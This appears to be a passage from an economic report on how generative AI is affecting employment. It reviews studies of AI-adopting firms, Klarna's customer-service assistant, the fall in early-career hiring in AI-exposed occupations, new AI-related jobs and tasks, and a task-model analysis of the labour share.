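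Humlum and Vestergaard also examined whether workplaces that adopted AI caused the recent fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations in Denmark. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a similar fall in American payroll data. In Denmark, the early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Workplaces that encourage AI use would explain only about 0.14 points of this fall, even if every one of them had the largest decline consistent with the estimates.

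An employment effect of zero could mean that AI displaced nobody, or that growth made up for the jobs it displaced. Humlum and Vestergaard could not measure growth directly, because their revenue data end in 2022. They think employers absorbed the technology by reorganising work, and 85 percent of chatbot users reported spending the time they saved on other tasks.

| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Data end | Employment at adopters |
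|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Workplaces that encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No change in hours |
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms that buy GitHub Copilot | June 2025 | Technical hiring −29%, headcount unchanged |
| Bonin and colleagues | Firms that first used AI in 2023 | Late 2025 | −11% compared with trend |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Companies with generative AI in their job advertisements | March 2026 | Senior +6.7%, junior −3% |

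The studies' different end dates explain only part of the disagreement between the two Danish studies. Bonin and colleagues have almost a year more of data, during which the gap they find grew from 6 to 11 percent. But it had already reached 6 percent by around the end of 2024, when Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a gap above 2 percent.

The measure of adoption probably matters more. Bonin and colleagues compare firms that used AI with firms that reported not using it. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison group includes many users, since 41 percent of workers had tried chatbots at work even where the employer did not promote them. Encouragement alone raised this share to 76 percent. If the effect of AI were proportional to the share of workers who had used it, comparing these two groups would show a little under half of the effect. A 6 percent effect would then appear as less than 3 percent,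 much closer to the 2 percent limit. Some workplaces may also have started encouraging chatbots only shortly before the survey, leaving little time for employment to respond.

Firm size could explain much of the rest of the difference. Humlum and Vestergaard invited all the relevant workers at each workplace they chose, so large workplaces supplied more of the answers. If their estimates also give these workplaces more weight, they mainly describe large employers, where Bonin and colleagues also found no change in total employment. The remaining difference may come from errors in the trends that Bonin and colleagues used.

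Managers' reports are closer to Humlum and Vestergaard's result. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. These answers do not contradict the fall in hiring that Raymond and Dillon found, because an executive would notice layoffs but might overlook a few vacancies that the firm never advertised.

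The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. Because they expected output to grow less than productivity, their firms would need fewer workers.

### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. The company described this as the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

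Klarna's AI assistant is an example of automation because it answered customers itself. But Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside contractors, so most of the displaced work would not have appeared on its own payroll. A study that links a firm's AI use to its wage payments would miss such losses.

Klarna's workforce fell 38 percent, from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, CNBC reported in May 2025 from the company's share prospectus. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, partly credited AI. But Klarna had also stopped hiring and had not replaced many of the employees who left, and in May 2022, before ChatGPT, it had already announced that it would cut about a tenth of its staff. The fall in headcount therefore doesn't measure how many jobs AI replaced.

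In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered the quality of its service. The company began recruiting customer service staff again so that customers could always reach a human. Its early figures on speed and satisfaction had overstated how completely the assistant could replace agents. The 700 is not a count of job losses, since contractors could move agents to other clients.

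## Is AI displacing workers at the start of their careers?

Since late 2022, employment of young Americans has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown in the others. The fall came from less hiring, not from more dismissals. AI is a plausible cause of part of the fall. But the gap between the more and less exposed occupations is much smaller in some national data, and economists disagree about how much of it is due to remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Unemployment among recent graduates did not clearly rise in summer 2026.

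### Why beginners might lose tasks first

A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, including the cost of errors and checking. Beginners' tasks often meet this condition. A junior accountant might match invoices to payments, fill in standard forms and draft routine letters. The firm has written instructions for these tasks, can hand over each one separately, and can have a senior colleague check the results against the records in a few minutes. The senior accountant decides whether to believe a client's explanation, which takes unwritten judgement learned from earlier cases.

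Suppose AI takes over 10 percent of juniors' tasks and 2 percent of seniors' tasks, and the savings let the firm grow enough to need 4 percent more of both groups. Junior employment then falls by about 6 percent and senior employment rises by about 2 percent.

This result doesn't necessarily follow from the framework. In the customer-support study described earlier, an AI assistant helped the least skilled agents most. Such a tool could make beginners more attractive to hire, if they still do the task.

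### What the payroll records show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. The latest version, released on 12 August 2026, follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

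Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was therefore

$$1-\frac{0.89}{1.10}\approx 19\%$$

below where it would have been if it had kept pace. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed group, so the records show no widespread displacement.

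Employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, but young workers already in those occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed occupations, perhaps because firms are slow to change wages. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used a different method and reported a 16 percent decline. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, to remove shocks that affect a whole firm. For example, if a bank with many young analysts stopped all hiring because interest rates had risen, a simple comparison of occupations might make AI look responsible for the loss of analysts.

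The 2026 version leads with the simpler comparison, so the change from 16 to 19 percent doesn't show how much the gap has grown. By the simpler method, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and filled in many missing occupations. These changes barely affected the simple comparison, but they weakened part of the within-firm evidence.

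| Within-firm decline, ages 22–25, compared with the least exposed group | August 2025 version | August 2026 version, same rules for including firms |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed group | 11% | 5%, not statistically significant |
| Second most exposed group | 10% | 12% |

With looser rules that include more firms, the 2026 estimates are about 7 and 11 percent, both statistically significant. If AI caused the decline, we would expect the most exposed group to lose the most. It did not, but exposure scores are imprecise, so this is only weak evidence against AI as the cause.

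### Where AI automates and where it assists

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index to see whether the type of AI use matters. The index matches conversations with the chatbot Claude to the tasks in O\*NET. It classes a use as "automative" if the AI substitutes for a person's work, as when someone asks Claude to write a whole report, and as "augmentative" if the AI complements that work, as when someone asks it to explain an accounting rule.

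The labels "automative" and "augmentative" don't match the task model's terms, and neither identifies new tasks. An accountant who has Claude write a spreadsheet formula counts as an automative user, but may keep the job and get more done, as with any better tool. "Augmentative" use also differs from labour-augmenting technology, which multiplies what workers produce in their existing tasks. To avoid this confusion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues now write "complementary usage".

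The table gives their estimates of how employment changed in occupations with more of each use. Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation in that use, a typical difference between occupations.

| Age | More automative use | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6%, not significant |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0%, not significant |
| 41–49 | −0.8%, not significant | +2.4% |
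| 50 and over | −0.6%, not significant | +1.5%, weakly significant |

The decline in employment among the young is thus associated specifically with the use of AI to automate work. Usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 give a similar figure of −8.4 percent. But they don't support the 2025 version's claim that young people's employment grew where AI mostly complements workers. That estimate is now just below zero.

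The table's data come from Claude's consumer chatbot, so they may understate automation by firms. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that about half of chatbot use was augmentative, while 77 percent of the tasks that businesses ran through their own software connections to Claude were automated. The later usage data include both kinds of use.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether beginners are easier to replace in jobs that rely on written-down knowledge. They had a language model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on codified knowledge, which can be learned from textbooks or instructions, and on tacit knowledge, which is learned through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the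 result for tacit knowledge remained after accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation, so the evidence that experience protects older workers is firmer than the evidence that codified knowledge makes beginners replaceable.

Accounting for education also weakens the main result. Among firms in the data since 2018, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of graduates halves this gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. If the pandemic disrupted graduates' education and made them less employable, the lower figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI replaces knowledge that people learn at university, accounting for education removes part of that effect.

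### Why national surveys show less

The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data over the same years was 13 points.

The survey and the payroll data show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points respectively. They differ most in education, health and public administration. In the survey, exposed occupations in those sectors did much better than less exposed ones, though part of this comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the answers. ADP's payroll sample has relatively few workers in these sectors, so the 19 percent figure probably overstates the national gap.

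Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, instead studied unemployment among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees.

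The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate still did not rise significantly in 2026.

They chose summer 2026 because it may be the first summer when firms used AI widely enough to affect graduates. But they compare it with the previous four years, and the payroll gap was already growing for most of that time. If AI has been gradually reducing hiring since 2023, the baseline includes some of its effect.

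Graduates can also avoid unemployment by taking worse jobs. In *Graduating into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured the AI exposure of each college major by the occupations its recent graduates usually enter. In the September version, which the Census Bureau published, they estimate that the most exposed new graduates' initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

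EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no link between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment in an analysis dated 14 October 2026. It also found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

Job losses among beginners could easily go unnoticed in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11 percent fall among the young workers in those two groups is at most about 0.6 percent of total employment. If firms hired older people for the same occupations instead, the mix of occupations would not change.

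An indicator from the ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, shows a pattern in Germany like the American one. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employment is falling among people starting careers in highly exposed occupations, while total employment is stable. This makes purely American causes less likely, but doesn't rule out causes that both countries share, such as higher interest rates or more remote work.

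### Interest rates and earlier overhiring

Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet in which job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit this timing better than AI does. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

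Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates and found almost exactly the same gap for young workers. Highly sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The timing of the later decline is harder to explain by interest rates, because the gap kept growing after rates stabilised and began to fall.

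Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the results, which suggests that the decline is not mainly due to technology firms hiring too many people during the pandemic and then cutting back.

Exposed occupations in general also did unusually well in the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. A return to normal would explain the first 13 points of the fall, which had happened by November 2022, but not the other 17, which took employment below its earlier relative level.

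These results make AI a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reaches a similar view. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline in entry-level employment became notable only in 2024, by which time AI was more capable and more firms used it.

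### Remote work and offshoring

Remote work could reduce hiring of beginners because they learn less when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that Harvard economist David Deming favours this explanation, partly because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. A New York Fed analysis found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs they could do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence of higher unemployment in 2026 where remote work was more available.

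The two studies that most directly compare AI exposure with remote work disagree on whether AI exposure predicts less junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that AI exposure no longer clearly predicted less junior hiring after they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same test on ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring, but remote work did not. Lambert and Schindler define junior workers by role and Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age, which may explain part of the difference.

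The two causes may also work together. Firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI, perhaps because they had already digitized their work.

Offshoring would affect many of the same jobs, since work that someone can do from home can often move abroad. But the gap also appears in exposed occupations that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, where neither offshoring nor remote work can easily explain the decline.

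Some evidence links the decline to AI use more directly. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and by less in the states where they use it least. These states differ in many other ways, including how much of their work is remote. Evidence from firms is stronger, but only for one occupation. In the study of software contracts described earlier, GitHub Copilot reduced the hiring of junior software engineers by about 40 percent, and the timing of contract reviews was unrelated to interest rates or remote work. AI adopters' affiliates in 41 countries also shifted towards senior staff, and hiring fell at small Danish adopters. Both findings are consistent with AI displacing junior workers, but neither establishes AI as the cause.

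### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays steady

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 young people. Each year 300 leave and employers hire 300 others. If employers hire only 260, employment falls by 40, or 4 percent, without any dismissals. Of the 40 people who would otherwise have been hired, perhaps 30 take other jobs, 6 go back to university and 4 look for work, so only 4 are unemployed.

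Something similar happened in the ADP data. The decline in exposed occupations reduced total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds by about 6 percent, but growth in the other occupations offset about 4 percentage points, so the total fell by only 2 percent.

Unemployment among recent graduates has still risen over a longer period. It was 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Among workers of all ages, SIEPR found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

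Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes beginners' difficulties to a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. When employers hire little and existing staff stay in their jobs, people without a job suffer most. EPI makes the same argument and points out that hiring is weak across industries, not just in those that employ many graduates.

Weak hiring can explain why beginners do worse than experienced workers, but it doesn't readily explain why young people's employment grew by 10 percent in occupations less exposed to AI. More exposed jobs require a degree more often, so people enter them later, and a hiring slowdown could affect 22–25-year-olds more in those jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between more and less exposed occupations among those with few graduates.

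Weak hiring may also have reduced white-collar employment as a whole. A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 growth would have produced. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the researchers attribute the shortfall to weaker hiring rather than layoffs. The estimate assumes that the earlier growth would have continued, and the researchers accept that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may have contributed. A firmer figure is that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

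In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average. If that share had averaged 20 percent, a 5 percent decline would reduce it only to 19 percent. Most of the fall in entry-level openings may therefore come from firms advertising fewer jobs of every kind.

### Who becomes experienced if firms hire fewer beginners?

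Junior tasks also train people. An accountant who has matched thousands of invoices knows what a normal one looks like and notices when something is off. Former Federal Reserve economist Claudia Sahm has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared, according to EconoTimes.

Hiring fewer beginners would reduce the supply of senior staff slowly. For example, a profession that hires 100 beginners a year, of whom 40 become senior after five years and then work for another 20, has 800 senior members. If it permanently hires 19 percent fewer beginners, the number of senior members stays the same for five years. After ten years it has fallen by 38, or about 5 percent, and the loss reaches 19 percent only after 25 years.

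A shortage of senior staff would raise their pay and give firms a reason to train more beginners, but those beginners would take another five years to become senior. A firm also has little reason to train them before the shortage arrives, because a competitor can hire them away. Beginners have traditionally paid for part of their training by doing useful routine work for low wages. If AI does that work more cheaply, training them costs the firm more. Luis Garicano calls this the "AI Becker problem", after Gary Becker, the economist who analysed why firms are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere.

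AI could also shorten the training, as it did for new agents in the customer-support study, but this helps only those who get hired. It is less clear that a tool can teach a senior accountant's judgement, which depends on seeing how decisions turn out over several years. If AI eventually takes over senior tasks too, the profession may need fewer senior members. Otherwise, firms that stopped hiring beginners in the 2020s could face a shortage of senior staff in the 2030s that higher pay cannot quickly fix.

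## Is AI creating new tasks for people?

AI has created some new work for people, including several hundred thousand American jobs under titles that were rare or unknown before 2022. It has also added tasks to existing jobs, though the best evidence so far shows no effect on hours or pay. Many of the jobs that news reports credit to AI involve work that people already did, such as wiring buildings.

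In the task model, technology reinstates labour when it creates new tasks for people. A "head of AI", who decides which systems a company should use, is an example, because the occupation barely existed five years ago. A teacher who checks homework for signs of a chatbot is another, because the task is new even though the job is old. An electrician who wires a data centre is not an example, because the work is much the same as wiring a hospital. AI has raised demand for that work and may raise the electrician's pay, but it hasn't created a new task.

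The distinction affects how long the jobs last. Employment in construction depends on how much firms build each year, not on how many data centres exist. If spending on data centres stopped growing, it would add no more building jobs, and if it fell, some builders would lose theirs. A new task, by contrast, can provide work until a machine takes it over or customers no longer want it done.

### The million jobs credited to AI

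In September 2026, The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* estimated that AI had created about 1 million American jobs, while some 200,000 layoffs had been attributed to it since mid-2023. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Destroy Jobs* (2026) reports that about 320,000 of those jobs are in five industries that build and equip data centres, where employment has grown faster than its earlier trend. The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the Economist article's estimate that the professions closest to AI, such as software development and data science, have about 730,000 more jobs than their earlier growth implied.

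Data-centre jobs mostly involve existing kinds of work. Spending on data-centre construction was running at more than 75 billion dollars a year, up nearly 60 percent in twelve months. Installation and maintenance jobs in data centres advertised about 40 percent more pay than similar jobs elsewhere. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What’s Powering the Job Market*, finds that four industries tied to data centres and utilities account for essentially all of the year's net job growth in construction and manufacturing. This large increase in labour demand comes from an investment boom.

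The 730,000 professional jobs are harder to classify because some of the workers build AI systems or adapt them for customers, while others write ordinary software. Both this figure and the earlier estimate that white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its trend depend on which trend is used.

The figure of 200,000 layoffs also does not measure how much work AI has displaced. Firms have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, and layoff counts do not include jobs that were never advertised.

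### New occupations

Some people now label the data that AI systems learn from, or judge the systems' answers. Companies also employ "forward-deployed engineers", who adapt a system to a customer's needs, and specialists who check that its use complies with the law. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told the New York Times that Box has 13 job categories that did not exist two years earlier (PYMNTS, *Meet the Jobs That Didn't Exist Before AI*, 2026). A category may contain only a few people, so this figure shows the variety of new jobs more than the number of people doing them.

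Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute estimates that AI-specific roles make up about 1 percent of professional jobs. The United States has about 70 million professional jobs, even counting managers, so 1 percent is about 700,000. Tech Times UK converts the estimate into a million jobs, but that would require 100 million professionals in a country with about 160 million workers. *One Million Jobs, Zero Apocalypse* (Bolt, 2026) reports a similar number from LinkedIn, which counted 640,000 new AI jobs between 2023 and 2025. Levanon's estimate and LinkedIn's count probably both include some existing work under new job titles, since many "AI engineers" would have been called machine-learning engineers in 2021.

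These jobs pay well on average. In August 2026 LinkedIn reported that the typical American AI job posting listed pay of about 177,000 dollars, compared with 80,000 for other postings. Much of the gap exists because many of these jobs are for engineers, who earned more than average before AI too. The figure is also a poor guide to the pay of data labellers, many of whom work for contractors and are paid by the piece.

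Women made up 26 percent of AI hires in 2025, compared with 50 percent of other hires. The new jobs also may not replace those that beginners have lost, because a job advertised at $177,000 is rarely a first job. The 700,000 new jobs equal about 0.4 percent of American employment, slightly less than the fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, which was at most 0.6 percent and not all due to AI.

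Supervising AI may never employ many people. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, identify 17 emerging types of role, mainly for people who work alongside AI systems, govern them or run them in particular fields. But they also imagine one person catching the errors of fifty bookkeeping agents. If each agent did the work of one bookkeeper, fifty jobs would disappear for every reviewer's job created. The ratio is an assumption, but a firm would save little by automating if every agent needed its own reviewer.

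AI has already begun to take over some of the new tasks, such as checking AI-written code, which only recently became common. At the software company that set out to double its output, AI was reviewing most code changes within a year.

Data labelling is going the same way. Eloundou and colleagues relied partly on people to label tasks for their exposure scores. A later study of job advertisements, described below, used a language model to label at least 28 million of them. At ten seconds each, labelling them by hand would have taken about 40 people a year. Probably nobody would have paid for that, so few people lost work to the model, but it shows that little of the simpler labelling still needs a person.

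### New tasks in existing jobs

In the Danish survey of late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers in 11 exposed occupations whether chatbots had given them entirely new tasks. About 8 percent of chatbot users said yes where the employer did not promote AI, and about 17 percent where it did. Some people who had never used a chatbot also reported new tasks.

Humlum and Vestergaard report that about 42 percent of the new tasks involved producing content, such as drafts and ideas. Thirty-five percent involved reviewing AI output and compliance, including detecting AI-written homework and checking legal accuracy. About 26 percent involved integrating AI, for example by writing rules for chatbot use or fitting chatbots into the firm's routines.

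Not all of this is reinstatement in the model's sense. A marketing manager who starts making illustrations with a chatbot has a task that is new to the manager, but an illustrator may have done it before. Reviewing is often what remains of an automated task. If AI drafts a document that would have taken a lawyer an hour to write, and the lawyer spends ten minutes checking it, AI has displaced 50 minutes of work. Counting the ten minutes as a new task would overstate both displacement and reinstatement. Detecting AI-written homework is a new task, but it raises the cost of teaching without teaching students more. It therefore doesn't yield a surplus, which is the reason firms adopt new tasks in the model.

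The amount of labour the new tasks absorb depends on how long they take. If the 17 percent of chatbot users who took on new tasks spent a tenth of their time on them, those tasks would account for 1.7 percent of all chatbot users' hours. Workers could fit that into the time AI saves them, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on hours or earnings, even among people who had taken on new tasks.

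American firms that use AI report new tasks about as often as automated ones. In a Census Bureau survey that Noahpinion describes, 11 percent of them said AI had introduced a task that no one had been doing, and 10 percent said it had performed a task that an employee used to do. Far more, 44 percent, said it had supplemented employees' existing work. Noahpinion concludes that new tasks are probably keeping up with the ones AI replaces. But the survey results count firms, not hours of work, and don't show whether people or AI do the new tasks. A shop could report a new task because AI now answers customers at three in the morning, even though no employee does that work.

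### How job advertisements have changed

Job advertisements describe tasks in employers' own words and appear as soon as a firm wants someone to do them. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used them to separate changes in which jobs firms advertise from changes in the tasks they ask for within the same jobs.

Their data cover more than 188 million American online job postings from January 2021 to June 2025, collected by the company Lightcast. They drew a random 5 percent sample within each combination of occupation, industry and seniority, which left about 9.4 million postings. One language model extracted between three and ten tasks from each posting, and another classified each task by whether generative AI could at least halve the time it takes. Tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software counted half, and tasks tied to specialised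 skills counted double. The result is an exposure score between 0 and 1 for each posting. For example, a retail sales job scored 0.07 and a technical consultant's job 0.87.

Let $w_c$ be the share of postings in job type $c$ and $E_c$ its average exposure. The change in average exposure since 2021 is then

$$\Delta E=\sum_c \Delta w_c\,E_{c}+\sum_c w_{c}\,\Delta E_c+\sum_c \Delta w_c\,\Delta E_c,$$

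where $w_c$ and $E_c$ without a $\Delta$ have their 2021 values. The first sum is reallocation between jobs, the second is redesign within jobs, and the last is the interaction of the two.

Suppose half of all postings are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for warehouse workers, with an exposure of 0.2. The average is 0.4. If analysts fall to 45 percent of postings, the average drops to 0.38 through reallocation. If the mix stays the same but the analyst postings change and their exposure falls to 0.56, the average also drops to 0.38, but through redesign.

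Average exposure in the real data reached 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378, and then partly recovered. The table shows how much each kind of change contributed from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, when exposure fell below its 2021 level.

| Postings | Average exposure, before and after ChatGPT | Reallocation | Redesign | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.435 → 0.419 | 60% | 18% | 22% |
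| Intermediate | 0.388 → 0.374 | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 0.595 → 0.571 | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| All | 0.404 → 0.389 | 52% | 39% | 9% |

Employers thus changed the tasks within jobs as well as the mix of jobs they advertised, and a study that gives each occupation a fixed exposure score would miss the change in tasks. The two changes often occurred together for junior posts, with firms advertising more of the types of job whose tasks were becoming less exposed to AI and fewer of those becoming more exposed.

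But employers can redesign a job without creating new tasks. If an advertisement lists ten equally important tasks and AI could speed up four of them, its exposure score is 0.4. An employer who drops one of the four lowers the score to 0.33. An employer who keeps all ten and adds one that AI can't help with lowers it to 0.36. The score falls in both cases, but only the added task could be reinstatement, and even that might be an old task moved from another job. Some new work raises the score. Wang and colleagues give the example of a posting for someone to develop AI agents, which their model classed as partly exposed.

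The shift is also small, about 1.5 points on a scale of 100, and AI may not have caused all of it. Firms began moving away from the more exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation within each sector to check whether a slump in sectors such as finance explained the results. Reallocation became smaller but redesign barely changed, so the evidence that employers rewrote jobs is stronger than the evidence that AI changed which jobs they advertised.

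### What workers say

The sociologist Dixon (2026) surveyed 1,250 employed Americans through the polling company YouGov between 30 July and 4 August 2026 and reported the results in *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now*, an article for The Conversation. About 6 percent said that since 2023 they had got a job that did not exist before AI, about 3 percent that they had lost a job because of AI, and about 9 percent that they had received a promotion or advancement related to it.

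Six percent of American workers would be nearly 10 million people, more than ten times the estimated number of AI-specific jobs. Some of the difference may be real, because a new accountant at an AI company does not have an AI job title. But surveys easily overstate rare things. If 0.4 percent of workers truly had such a job, the total would reach 6 percent if just one in 18 of the others read the question loosely. People who join online panels may also be unusually likely to do other small jobs online, such as labelling data.

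The 3 percent figure has different problems. As Dixon points out, workers can't be sure whether AI caused a change in their job, and the survey left out everyone without one. This omission probably has little effect on the figure, since unemployment was 4.1 percent. Even if a tenth of the unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, the figure would rise only to about 3.3 percent. A bigger problem is that the question asks about lost jobs, so it misses graduates whom nobody hired. The survey therefore doesn't show that AI has created twice as many jobs as it has destroyed, though it does make very large losses among people now in work unlikely.

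### Is this slow by the standards of earlier technology?

Autor and colleagues estimate that 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940, an average increase of nearly 0.8 percentage points a year. At that pace, about 3 percent of workers, or 5 million people, would move into new kinds of work over four years. Seven hundred thousand AI jobs are about a seventh of that.

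This is not obviously slow for a single technology, because the 60 percent includes new work from every source. Aviation took decades to produce enough aeroplane designers for the census index to list them. But AI is spreading much faster than aviation did, so it may also displace workers sooner. A share of one seventh also means that most new work must come from other sources.

Official statistics would be late to record anything larger. The current American classification of occupations dates from 2018. Wang and colleagues note that O\*NET, the government's database of tasks, resurveys each occupation only about every five years. The listed tasks stay the same in between. If the surveys are spread evenly, only about 40 percent of occupations have been resurveyed in the past two years, when AI use at work became common. Researchers who ask workers about O\*NET's tasks, as Bick and colleagues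 did, can therefore detect AI helping with a listed task but not creating a new one. Official statistics can record lost work without this delay, because it already has an occupational title and code.

Some new work should be visible despite the delay, because payroll records include a worker's hours and pay whatever the job is called, and a new kind of job appears in them as growth in an older category. If reinstatement were already strong, hours or pay should have risen where workers report new tasks, and AI-related job titles should be common well outside the industries that build the technology. The Danish records showed no such rise by the end of 2024, and Levanon finds the highest concentrations of AI roles, 4 to 5 percent, in technology and life sciences. Uncounted new work is most likely to be among the 730,000 additional jobs for engineers, software developers and similar professionals,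 but measuring how much of their work is new would require asking them what tasks they do.

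## Would new tasks still employ people if AI could do them too?

If AI could learn each new task soon after it appeared, new tasks would do little to support the labour share, even if the economy created many of them. People could probably still find work, because computing power is limited and customers want a person to do some work. Economists disagree about what that work would pay, partly because they compare future wages with different starting points.

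### Why people are supposed to get the new tasks

In their 2019 model, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that the ratio $\gamma_L(z)/\gamma_K(z)$ rises with $z$, so people's advantage over machines is greatest in the newest tasks. They also assume that these tasks lie beyond the automation boundary $I$, so machines can't perform them at first. Both assumptions are less secure for AI than for machines that needed programmed rules.

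Suppose new tasks replace a fraction $n$ of all tasks each year, and machines take over each task $T$ years after it appears. The boundary $I$ then stays a distance $nT$ behind $N$. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, the labour share settles at

$$s_L=N-I=nT.$$

If new tasks replace 2 percent of all tasks a year and people do each one for 30 years before it is automated, the labour share is 60 percent. If AI shortens that period to 10 years, the share falls to 20 percent, and doubling the creation of new tasks would raise it only to 40 percent. If AI can do every new task as soon as it appears, the labour share falls to zero. Cheap labour would also stop encouraging inventors to create new tasks, since those tasks would no longer need labour.

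Pay can still rise if AI performs the new tasks, even though the labour share falls. In the earlier example, people gained one new task for every 100 existing ones, and the labour share rose from 60 to 60.4 percent. If AI performs that task instead, the share falls to 59.4 percent. But with freely supplied capital, workers still receive the whole productivity gain, so average pay rises by the same 0.37 percent, provided some tasks still need people.

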